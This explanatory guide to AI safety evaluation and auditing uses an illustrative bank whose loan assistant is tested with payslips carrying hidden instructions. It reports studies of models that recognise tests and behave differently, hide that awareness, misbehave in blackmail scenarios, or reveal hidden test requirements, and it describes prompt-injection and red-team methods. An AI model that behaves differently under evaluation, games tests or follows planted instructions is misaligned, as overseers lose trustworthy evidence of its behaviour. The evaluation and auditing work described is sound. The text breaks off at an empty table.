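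*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety benchmarks for agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. Both figures come from the same answers, so the choice of metric determined how closely the score tracked general knowledge.

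R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Of the records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, even though they had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Benchmark scores therefore need a trivial baseline, as does the scoring model's accuracy.

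A model may also appear safe because it is weak. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good safety score. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored as the safest of 18 models on this measure, and it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an old model that can't produce a weapon design. If the bank's current assistant passes a test because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions, a more capable replacement might fail it.

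A test's correlation with general ability is acceptable when better reasoning reduces the risk being tested, such as the risk that the assistant misstates repayment terms. The score misleads when the bank uses it as evidence about something else, such as whether the assistant obeys a hostile instruction. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests. This is some evidence that both measure compliance with harmful requests, although with 19 models the interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

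The bank can't do this analysis with only the three or four models it is considering. Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores in seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or above, or −0.5 or below.

Statistical methods that extract a few underlying abilities from many benchmarks may not solve the problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that these supposed abilities often just reflect model size.

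### Leaked test items

A model can score well because the test questions were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Given a few examples from a benchmark, some models wrote out other questions from it, with answer options and answers, that were not in the input. The paper also cites audits in which a coding agent, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. Its predecessor did so in none of its attempts.

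The paper proposes recalculating the score with every leaked item marked wrong. Suppose the bank assistant's score of 88% came from a benchmark of 1,000 items, and a tester finds that 150 of them have leaked. If the assistant answered all 150 correctly, its score falls from 880 to 730 correct answers, or 73%. This is probably too harsh, because the assistant might have answered some of those items correctly even if they hadn't leaked. The tester could instead leave the leaked items out, which gives 730 of 850, or 86%. An auditor should ask for both figures. If they lead to different decisions, the bank needs to test the assistant on new questions.

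Neither figure corrects for leaks the tester missed, since a model may have learned from an item without being able to write it out. The bank can avoid most of the problem by writing its own test questions and keeping them private. It should also make sure the supplier does not train on them, because every test sends the questions to the supplier's model.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with new questions, a language model like the assistant may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The bank's scoring model can't do this, because it applies the same calculation to every application.

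In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the ranking measure from the hospital study. Guessing would score 0.5. For each of the three commercial developers, the newest model scored higher than the older ones. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results do not show that models consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour.

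The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated robot control, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of episodes where it did not. This comparison can't establish that suspecting a test caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

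Experiments that change the reasoning itself can give better evidence of what causes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed these remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved more in some scenarios.

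Some evaluators have already withheld results for this reason. Anthropic declined to publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test (model documentation, quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model that appeared to recognise the evaluation. Searching a model's reasoning for such remarks is not enough, since Anthropic found in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

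Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is along with its results. The bank could mix 200 test conversations with 200 real ones, after removing personal data, and ask the assistant's language model to identify the tests. If it gets 360 of the 400 right, the testers should look for what distinguishes the tests, such as perfect spelling or the same invented name in every one. If it gets about 200 right, it is probably guessing, but it could also be concealing what it can detect, which Li and colleagues did not test for.

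### Transfer to real use

A valid test may still be a poor predictor of what happens in use, because applicants' questions and conditions differ from those in the test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can change test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The results differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was a question. If the bank tests only with questions, it may not learn how the assistant responds to an applicant who writes, "I assume I can skip the first payment."

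Safety scores also depend on the surrounding situation. When Emmerson and colleagues placed benchmark items in simulated workplaces, the models' average safety scores changed by between −21 and +8 points. The bank therefore can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting a fixed margin.

A published score sometimes describes a different system from the one in use. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some scores for Claude Fable 5 included answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a task. One tester, Vals AI, published a set of scores with those answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. Which set is relevant to a customer depends on whether the customer's system switches models in the same way.

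The best check on transfer is to make a prediction from the test and compare it with what happens after release. In the bank's test of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the assistant made two unwanted edits. At that rate, the bank should expect about eight in the first 20,000 real conversations. Because two is a small count, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29. If staff find 40, the test conversations probably left out something that triggers unwanted edits, and the bank should use the 40 cases to improve the test. The comparison works only if staff check for unwanted edits systematically, since applicants may not notice or report them.

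### Agreement between the people who draw the links

Deciding whether a test fits a mechanism takes judgement, so the bank should have two people link tests to mechanisms independently. Suppose they both consider the same 100 pairs, each consisting of one mechanism and one test.

| | Second mapper links the pair | Second mapper does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mapper links the pair | 20 | 10 | 30 |
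| First mapper does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The mappers agree on 80 pairs, or 80%. But each of them links 30% of the pairs, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, calculated as for the two readers of the assistant's answers, is

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

This is low enough that the mappers should discuss the 20 disputed pairs and try again with new pairs. If one mapper had drawn all 20 disputed links, it would probably be because that person accepts weaker evidence.

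Kappa values are comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way. Bean and colleagues reported a mean kappa of 0.524 for two experts reviewing each of 46 articles, which looks the same as the bank's, but they used the Brennan–Prediger version, which assumes that every answer is equally likely by chance. With two possible answers, that makes chance agreement 50%, and the bank's mappers would score (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

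The links can be wrong even when mappers agree closely. In the study by Prandi and colleagues, the language model agreed well with the experts overall but still classified thousands of text-only questions as tests of several media. Two mappers with the same training can make the same mistake, so the bank still needs the checks on each test.

The mappers can also raise both figures by including pairs that obviously don't belong together, such as wrong labels in the loan records and a prompt-injection test. If they added 100 such pairs and both rejected all of them, agreement would rise to 90% and kappa to 0.61, although they would still disagree about the same 20 pairs. An auditor should therefore also ask how many of the links proposed by either mapper were proposed by both, which here stays at 20 of 40 however many obvious pairs they add.

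## Turning test results into graded findings

The bank's testers uploaded 200 payslips with hidden instructions, and no application changed. A board member who reads "0 of 200" cannot tell from that whether the assistant is safe enough to release. Someone has to turn the number into a judgement, but guidance on testing often leaves out this step. For example, a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpreting results from its scope.

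### From a probe to a grade

Eticas grades results in fixed steps. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate these steps with the leak of email addresses described earlier. The figures are for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023, so they show how the method works but are not evidence about current models.

| Step | What it is | In the leakage case |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A procedure that exercises one mechanism; each observation it produces is a "check" | Ask for a person's email address after showing the model zero, one or three examples of such a disclosure |
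| Metric | A number computed from the output by a fixed formula | The model reveals the address in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials |
| Severity | A level from 0 to 5 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| Subcategory grade | A letter from A to E, based on the highest severity | E, with the flag "systemic" |
| Dimension grade | A letter for a whole category such as privacy, based on the worst subcategory and adjusted for how widespread the problems are | E |

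Metrics are converted to severities using *severity bands*, each a range of metric values assigned to one level of concern. Eticas sets the bands once for each class of system, and the auditors supply the values. The flag (isolated, focal or systemic) shows whether the worst result stood alone. Here it is systemic because two of the three checks reached severity 3 or above. The dimension grade is E because the auditors examined only one subcategory, so it does not describe privacy as a whole.

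The case also covers only one kind of data. *DecodingTrust* (2023), the study that produced the figures, tested 18 kinds and found that models revealed text such as email addresses more readily than numbers such as phone numbers. Eticas calculates the rate for each kind separately because pooling them would hide the worst result. If a model revealed email addresses in 90% of trials and never revealed the other 17 kinds, the pooled rate would be 5%.

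"Severity" here means how badly a system did in a test, which differs from the consequence rating in the bank's register. A model that leaks 84% of email addresses gets the same severity as one that leaks 84% of bank statements. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* raises a similar objection to a metric that counts leaked items without considering how sensitive they are. Eticas partly accounts for sensitivity by accepting that a single leak in a regulated setting may justify a higher severity, whatever the leak rate. The bank should still report the consequence rating next to the grade.

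### What justifies a severity band

Eticas assigns its top severity to leaks of memorised training data at a rate of 30%, but to leaks of data from a conversation only at 60%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set different thresholds because someone who types personal data into a conversation is somewhat aware of exposing it, while someone whose data was in the training set may have no idea that the model can reproduce it.

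This is a reason for a stricter limit on memorised data, but it does not explain why the limits are 30% and 60%. The researchers call the bands a first-pass calibration. Their reasoning also applies poorly to the bank, because an applicant who uploads a payslip expects the bank, but not a stranger, to read it. Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its other bands private, so a client who receives a grade should ask for the bands used to set it.

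A threshold also means little unless the probe is specified. In another DecodingTrust test, GPT-4 had to give the email addresses of about 3,300 people from their names. The researchers believed these addresses were in its training data. The model got 48% right after five examples with the same domain (the part after the @ sign) as the target, but only 0.3% after five examples with other domains. Only the 48% reaches Eticas's top band, and some of those correct answers may be guesses, since many addresses combine an initial and a surname.

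*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets most of its grades by dividing a system's share of unacceptable answers by that of a reference system, which represents the best small, openly available models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "very good" and 3 or more earns "poor", with "good" and "fair" in between. Only "excellent" has an absolute limit, of 0.1% unacceptable answers. Relative grades help buyers compare products, but they don't show whether a product is acceptable. A system with 2% unacceptable answers is "good" if the reference also has 2% and "poor" if the reference has 0.5%, although its users face the same risk either way.

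The bank can instead base its bands on how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose it expects strangers about as skilled as its testers to try to obtain an applicant's data 20 times a year. The bands below are illustrative.

| Severity | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 0.5% | Fewer than one in ten years |
| Medium | 0.5% to 5% | Between one in ten years and one a year |
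| High | Over 5% | More than one a year |

Eticas's top band begins at 60%, and at that rate the bank would expect 12 disclosures a year from 20 attempts. The 20 is a guess, so the bank should record it beside the bands. If the bank later finds 200 attempts a year in its logs, it has to divide both limits by ten.

### Grading by the worst result

The three disclosure rates for GPT-4-0314 average 45%, but that average doesn't show that the model revealed nothing without examples and failed most of the time after three. Grading by the worst result keeps this information.

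The drawback is that an additional probe can worsen a grade but never improve it. If the auditors had tested GPT-4-0314 only without examples, the highest severity would have been 1. A supplier who wants a good grade therefore has a reason to run few, mild probes. Thorough auditors also get more false alarms. If each probe has an independent 5% chance of giving a misleadingly severe result, 14% of audits with three probes will have at least one such result, compared with 64% of audits with 20 probes.

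Two audits are comparable only if they use the same probes. Suppose last year's audit of the assistant used three probes and found a highest severity of 3, while this year's used the same three plus five new ones and found a highest severity of 4. On the three shared probes, the highest severity fell from 3 to 2, so the assistant improved on those. The 4 came from the new probes, and the weakness they revealed may already have existed last year. The auditor should report both the improvement and the weakness.

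The number of attempts has to match too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. These rates are not comparable because the first method was in effect counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, whereas the second was judged on one response per request.

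Scoring two AI systems with the same automated judge can still distort the comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it misses more failures in one system and raises more false alarms in the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. An auditor should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system separately.

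### The Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index is an online dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues described in September 2026. It covers 18 models, uses 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, and lets users switch between average and worst-case scores. Safer models score higher, up to a maximum of 100, and each score has a letter grade.

The dashboard groups its scores under four risks from the EU's Code of Practice: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Benchmarks measure much narrower behaviour, so the researchers linked each benchmark to a harm and then that harm to a legal risk. Readers can dispute either link. In one benchmark under harmful manipulation, a model has to name a nationality's role models, and its score falls if the list leans towards figures from autocratic regimes. Someone could accept that such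 a list is biased and still doubt that it is evidence of large-scale manipulation. The loss-of-control score comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power.

Emmerson and colleagues ran each item in its original form but left that result out of the grade, because the public version may have been in the models' training data. They also paraphrased the request, made it more or less formal, framed it differently, asked the model to reconsider its answer, and placed the request in a simulated workplace. The average uses the results from all these versions. The worst-case score averages each item's lowest result.

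Worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B all averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50, 49 and 36 respectively. Comparing only the averages would have hidden the large difference between Llama and the other two.

Part of such a drop can come from chance. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time regardless of wording. If the results for five versions of an item are independent, all five will be safe only 59% of the time. The worst-case score would then be 31 points below the average even though the wording made no difference. Evaluators could check for this by running the same wording five times and seeing how far the worst-case score falls below the average.

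Faulty rewrites can also lower a worst-case score. A human rater compared 96 rewritten requests with the originals and judged that 83% preserved the harm, but only 67% did for harmful manipulation. The rewrites were of three kinds, namely paraphrases, changes of formality and workplace scenarios. If errors in the three kinds are independent, about 42% of items have at least one rewrite that tests a different harm. Averaging dilutes the effect of a faulty rewrite, but under the worst-case rule its result may be the only one counted for that item.

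Users can also choose how much a model's general capability should count against it. The formula is

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on an index of general capability, and w is a weight from 0 to 1. Take two invented models and set w to 0.5, which makes the score the square root of s × (100 − c). Model A has a safety score of 81 and a capability of 64, so its score is √(81 × 36) = 54. Model B has a safety score of 64 and a capability of 19, so its score is √(64 × 81) = 72. At w = 0, where only safety counts, A leads by 81 to 64.

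The weighting reflects a real concern that a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. But the index measures general ability, not the ability to build weapons or break into computers. A bank choosing an assistant should compare the models at w = 0 and consider their capabilities separately. Otherwise, the weighting may lead it to choose a model that behaves worse and is also less useful.

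Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small, and people may overestimate their understanding. The result is still a good reason to print a grade's limits next to the grade.

### What a clean result leaves open

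A grade can also be wrong because the test was too small. Suppose a tester runs 60 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^60,

which is 5% when p is about 4.9%. If the rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. A single failure in the 60 trials would raise the limit to 7.7%.

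| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures at that rate in 20,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 970 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20 |

The bank needs about 600 clean trials to support a "low" severity rating for disclosure. DecodingTrust ran 100 for each kind of data and each setting, so its 0% result has an upper limit of about 3%, which the bank would have to treat as medium. Eticas placed the 51% result at severity 4, but its approximate 95% interval, 41% to 61%, just reaches the top band.

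A grade on its own does not show how uncertain the underlying score is. Errors by AILuminate's automated judge, for example, can make it unclear which of several grades a system should get. NIST combined test results into an index in a pilot evaluation, and it lists carrying the uncertainty in those results through to the index as remaining work.

The limits in the table also assume that the trials are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an approximate correction for test items that resemble one another. If the items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the tester divides the number of items by

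1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose the bank's testers made the 200 payslips from 20 templates, ten from each, and the correlation is 0.1. The 200 payslips are then worth about 105 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.5% to roughly 2.8%. Kaur recommends also fitting a statistical model of the groups before reporting an adjusted limit.

Testers often run each prompt only a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts in such shallow tests, and warns that this does not establish reliability under sustained use. Three independent clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for that prompt.

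A report also has to make clear what it counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt (1.2%) but not the rate per response, which would better describe what users receive.

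When a red team adapts each attack to the result of the last, the campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes 200 uploads. If the campaign fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%, so the count alone is almost uninformative. The bank can learn more by having separate teams attack a version of the assistant it knows is weak. Suppose such campaigns succeed against 90% of weak assistants and 10% of strong ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a strong assistant as with a weak one. If the campaigns instead succeed against 85% of strong assistants, failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a strong assistant, and the bank learns little from it.

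None of these calculations correct for test inputs that differ from real ones. Kaur notes that a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking test inputs to real ones. In Kaur's comparison of two attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, which the comparison did not include. The bank should present its 1.5% as an upper limit only for payslips like those it tested.

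The number of clean trials needed depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the bank considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Under Kaur's rule, the test must raise the odds that the assistant is safe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, this takes 915 clean trials. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204.

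### Writing the finding

"The assistant passed its security test" is a poor finding because a reader cannot tell what the testers tried or which version they tested. The bank could instead write the finding below, in which all details are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Criterion | No instruction in an uploaded document may change an application |
| Test | From 9 to 13 November 2026, the security team uploaded 200 payslips, made from 20 templates, to release 4.2 of the assistant |
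| Result | No application changed; the 95% upper limit is 1.5% for payslips of this kind, or roughly 2.8% after adjusting for shared templates |
| Other observations | The language model attempted 20 edits, which the server rejected because the applicant had not confirmed them |
| Conclusion | Release 4.2 met the criterion in this test |
| Limits | The test did not include photographed documents or attackers who adapt to failures |

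The finding includes the 20 attempted edits because they show that the result depended on the confirmation step. The conclusion names the release and the test because the evidence does not support the broader claim that the assistant is secure.

Findings about differences need similar care. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, reports 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61%, with a 95% interval of 1.94% to 6.10%. Models that followed a policy for adapting to the user failed in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 for unmodified models. The difference was not statistically significant, so the paper does not attribute it to the policy. But its interval runs from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the policy could make models substantially less safe. An audit report could therefore say that the test found no significant difference, but not that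 the policy is equally safe.

### Recording the remaining risk

After the test, the bank has to rate R5 again. If the test of typed instructions also went well, the bank could lower the likelihood from 3 to 2. The consequence stays at 3, so the score would fall from 9 to 6. The bank should not lower the likelihood to 1, because the assistant's safety depends on one confirmation step and attackers will try documents that the testers did not.

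For R4, the bank should keep the likelihood at 2 even if both completed tests went well, and it should list leaks between customers in the finding as an untested mechanism.

The bank should also record who accepts the remaining risk and what would reopen the decision. For R5, the entry might read: "A hidden instruction could still change an application if it gets past the confirmation step. The head of online lending accepts this risk until 31 March 2027. The bank will repeat the test sooner if it replaces the language model, changes the confirmation step or finds an unauthorised edit."

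## Planning an audit from the map

Suppose the bank's board hires an outside auditor in January 2027 to find out whether it can rely on the map and the findings. The auditor has six weeks, which is too short to repeat every test. The work has eight steps:

1. Agree on the claim and on who will rely on the report.
2. Fix the version of the system.
3. Choose the risks to examine.
4. Settle what the auditor may see and use.
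5. Select the tests.
6. Decide which tests to rerun and which of the bank's results to accept.
7. Draw the samples.
8. Report.

### The claim, its users and the version

The bank wants an opinion on its claim that, in every age band, the model will refuse at most 5% of the website applicants who would have repaid. The auditor should decline, because nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The bank and the auditor could agree on a narrower claim that can be checked against the bank's records, such as "in 2026, the approval rate in every age band was at least 80% of the highest band's rate". Because the bank would be promising applicants less, the report should state that the auditor did not examine the 5% claim.

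The report's contents depend on who will use it. The board has to decide whether the assistant may keep editing applications, so it needs to know how much depends on the confirmation step. A regulator would probably ask more about unequal approval. If the bank wants to publish the report, the auditor has to leave out the wording of any attack that worked.

The auditor then records the version of every component and asks the bank to change nothing until the tests are over. If the supplier does not agree to freeze its language model, the auditor can upload the same 50 payslips and ask the same 50 questions on the first and last days of testing. If the results differ clearly, tests from different weeks may have been run on different systems, and the auditor has to report them separately.

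### Scoping the risks with the BSI's finance catalogue

An auditor who works only from the bank's register will miss whatever the bank missed. Banks and insurers in the EU can compare their registers with the *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published on 2 June 2025 to support the EU's AI Act. It contains test criteria, suggests methods and tools for technical and document-based tests, and describes how to apply them.

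Two consultancies, d-fine and iason (2025), summarise the catalogue. According to d-fine, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, and each criterion comes with evaluation requirements, suitable test methods, guidance, possible tools, and references to regulations and standards. The BSI's project based the criteria on real uses of AI in finance, existing rules and standards, and technical risk assessments.

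An assessment starts with a questionnaire about the system's characteristics and risks, and the answers determine how to tailor the evaluation. A bank can use the catalogue to assess itself or give it to an outside auditor. The table matches the ten areas, as iason lists them, to the bank's example risks.

| Area of the catalogue | Example risk at the bank |
|---|---|
| AI security and robustness | R5: Hostile instructions alter an application |
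| IT security | R4: Disclosure of personal data |
| Monitoring | R3: Decline as applicants change |
| Performance | R3 |
| Human oversight | R6: Loan officers rely on the score unchecked |
| Fairness | R2: Lower approval of a protected group |
| Data quality and management | R1: Unrepresentative training data |
| Governance | None |
| Transparency | None |
| Development | None |

The auditor should check whether any of the other fourteen risks on the register belong in the last three areas. If none do, the bank may have overlooked a risk, such as applicants not knowing that a model scored them.

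The questionnaire is a weak point if the bank fills it in alone. If the bank described the assistant as a tool that only answers questions, the audit could omit criteria about the assistant's actions. The auditor should therefore check the answers against the system before accepting the shorter list of criteria.

In *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), a consultant at the German security firm usd objects that the catalogue defines no specific methods, thresholds or test processes. The BSI's own description contradicts this on methods and processes, although a suggested method isn't binding. The lack of thresholds is more serious, because two banks could apply the same criterion with different limits and both report that they met it. The consultant also points out that the BSI regards meeting the criteria as only a possible contribution to compliance with the AI Act. The firm, which sells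 its expertise to companies, concludes that they need a lot of expertise, possibly from outside.

### What each level of access makes possible

An auditor who can only send queries has roughly the same access as an applicant. Data, logs and interviews make more tests possible. The table shows how many of the twelve mechanisms on the bank's map an auditor could examine as access grows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Mechanisms within reach |
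|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Talk to the assistant and upload documents for invented applicants | 3 of 12: disclosure in conversation, typed instructions, hidden instructions |
| Queries, data and logs | Also compare loan records, decisions and repayments, and recognise training data in an answer | 9 of 12: also missing groups, wrong labels, both kinds of unequal approval, the changing mix of applicants, recall of training data |
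| Queries, data, logs and staff | Also study loan officers and question the supplier's engineers | 12 of 12: also leaks between customers, officers following wrong scores, officers no longer checking |
| All of these and model internals | Also read the scoring model's parameters | 12 of 12, with stronger evidence for some |

Access to the model's internals adds no mechanisms here, so if the bank resists sharing both the internals and the data, the auditor should give up the internals first. Access to the internals would matter more in a search for altered loan applications.

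More access can also make a test unnecessary. An auditor who can only query the model would have to change the applicant's sex in hundreds of applications to see whether the model uses it. If the auditor can inspect the model's inputs, they can check whether sex is among them and spend the time saved on fields that may stand in for it.

If the bank refuses access, the affected mechanisms stay in the report, marked "not examined: access refused". Leaving them out would let a reader assume that the auditor had examined them and found no problems.

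### When documents, interviews or monitoring replace a test

Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* distinguishes testing a product from testing the process behind it. A process test rests on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI applications. That assumption can be wrong, so auditors should prefer a product test where possible.

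The auditor cannot test for some risks directly. The auditor cannot examine the supplier's training data, so has to rely on the supplier's records of where the data came from. No test can reveal whether loan officers have enough time to disagree with the score, so the auditor has to ask them. Changes in the link between income and repayment take months to appear, so the auditor can only check that the bank monitors repayments and that someone responds to the alarms.

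A document may describe what the bank intended rather than what it did, and an officer may not admit to skipping checks. The auditor should therefore trace some cases through the records. If bank policy requires officers to open every payslip, the auditor can use the logs to see how often they did. If they opened 93 of 150, or 62%, the policy is poor evidence that officers check applications.

### Who chooses the tests

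The audited company usually pays the auditor, knows the system best and controls access to it, so it can influence which tests the auditor runs. Suppose there are five defensible tests for unequal approval, and a bank's model has an independent 50% chance of passing each. The model passes half the time if the auditor picks a test at random, but 97% of the time if the bank knows the results and picks the test, because the model needs to pass only one of the five. Real tests usually give similar results, which reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

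Pintz and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn, propose a selection method that addresses this conflict of interest. An assessor first identifies the quality criteria that matter for the system, then uses a taxonomy of test methods to find those that fit. The researchers define a test method broadly, as a procedure for collecting and evaluating evidence and measurable quantities, so a document review can count as one. With a taxonomy, the two sides can argue about whether a method fits the criterion instead of whether the model will pass.

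The auditor could apply such a method to the bank in three steps. First, the auditor lists the tests that fit the risk. For unequal approval, these include comparing approval rates, comparing true-positive rates, and changing one characteristic of an applicant to see whether the decision changes. Second, the auditor removes the tests that can't be done with the available access or data, such as comparing true-positive rates, since the outcomes of refused applicants are unknown. Third, the auditor chooses among the remaining tests using a rule fixed before anyone sees results, for example that tests on real decisions take priority over tests on invented ones. The bank may point out factual mistakes, and the auditor records its objections, but the bank has no vote on the choice.

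A taxonomy does not remove the conflict entirely. Somebody has to write it and decide which methods fit which criteria, and a company could try to influence those decisions too. The auditor also has interests, such as being hired again or using tools the audit firm already owns. The audit report should therefore list the methods the auditor rejected and explain why.

### Rerunning tests, accepting results and sampling

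The auditor should rerun a test if the risk is high and the test takes little effort. For example, recalculating approval rates from a year of decisions takes an hour or two. If a test takes a lot of effort, the auditor can accept the bank's result, provided the bank kept enough evidence to recompute it. If the bank kept only the result, the auditor has to repeat the test or mark the mechanism as untested.

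Rerunning the bank's 200 payslips would show whether its testers counted correctly, but the auditor needs new payslips for new evidence, because the bank's own staff wrote the originals and may have overlooked the same tricks as the people who built the filter. The auditor should also use more templates. If 200 payslips come from 100 templates, two from each, they are worth about 182 independent ones, given the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier. If no application changes, the 95% upper limit is then about 1.6%, compared with roughly 2.8% for the bank's 20 templates.

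An outsider often cannot rerun a developer's test because the test code is tied to the developer's software. In *A Modular AI Testing Framework for Trustworthy AI*, Pintz, Becker and Mock (2025) propose a design that keeps the test code and the tested system in separate software environments. Their working example tests models that detect objects in images, and the design may not work as easily for a chatbot with access to loan applications. But a separate test program would suit the bank, because the auditor could inspect the program, watch the bank run it and take away the results while the applicants' data stayed at the bank.

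Sampling catches common problems but can easily miss rare ones. The bank's testers found two unwanted edits in 5,000 conversations. If the auditor reread 300 of those conversations at random and found no edit that the testers had missed, there could still be about 50 missed edits in the 5,000. A program that compares every application before and after its conversation would find them all. The auditor should read conversations to check what a program can't, such as whether an answer misled the applicant.

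A sample also has to cover the people or cases that could differ. If ten officers handle most applications, 150 files drawn at random might include only a few from one of them. Drawing 15 files per officer avoids this.

### Lessons from TÜV Austria's audits

TÜV Austria started its AI audit catalogue in 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz, and its auditors extended it after several audits of systems already in use. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Schweighofer and colleagues list four problems they commonly encountered: data leakage, inadequate definitions of the application domain, neglect of biases, and a lack of controls for drift.

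The auditor can check for these four problems first, because all of them can be looked for in documents before running any tests. At the bank, the auditor would ask for the dates of the training and test loans, the written definition of the domain, the comparisons between groups, and the record of the last drift alarm and the staff's response. If the same loans are in both datasets, the 91% accuracy figure is worthless, and there is no point in checking it further until the bank has repeated the test. Without a written definition of the domain, TÜV Austria's statistical test of minimum performance cannot start.

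The auditors also assess the development team's competence, how it gathered data and built the model, and the monitoring after release. Testing the current model provides little evidence about the next one, which the same team will build. Companies that volunteer for certification are probably more careful than most, so the four problems may be more common elsewhere. TÜV Austria sells these audits, so it has a reason to stress how much they find, but a bank can check for each problem without hiring anybody.

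### The bank's audit plan

The plan below covers the bank's six example risks and all twelve mechanisms. The auditor starts on 1 February 2027 and reports on 12 March, so that the board has the result before 31 March, when the head of online lending's acceptance of R5 expires. The system under audit is release 4.2 of the assistant with the scoring model in use on 1 February. All details are illustrative.

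| Week | Mechanism | Work and sample size | Access | Open gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
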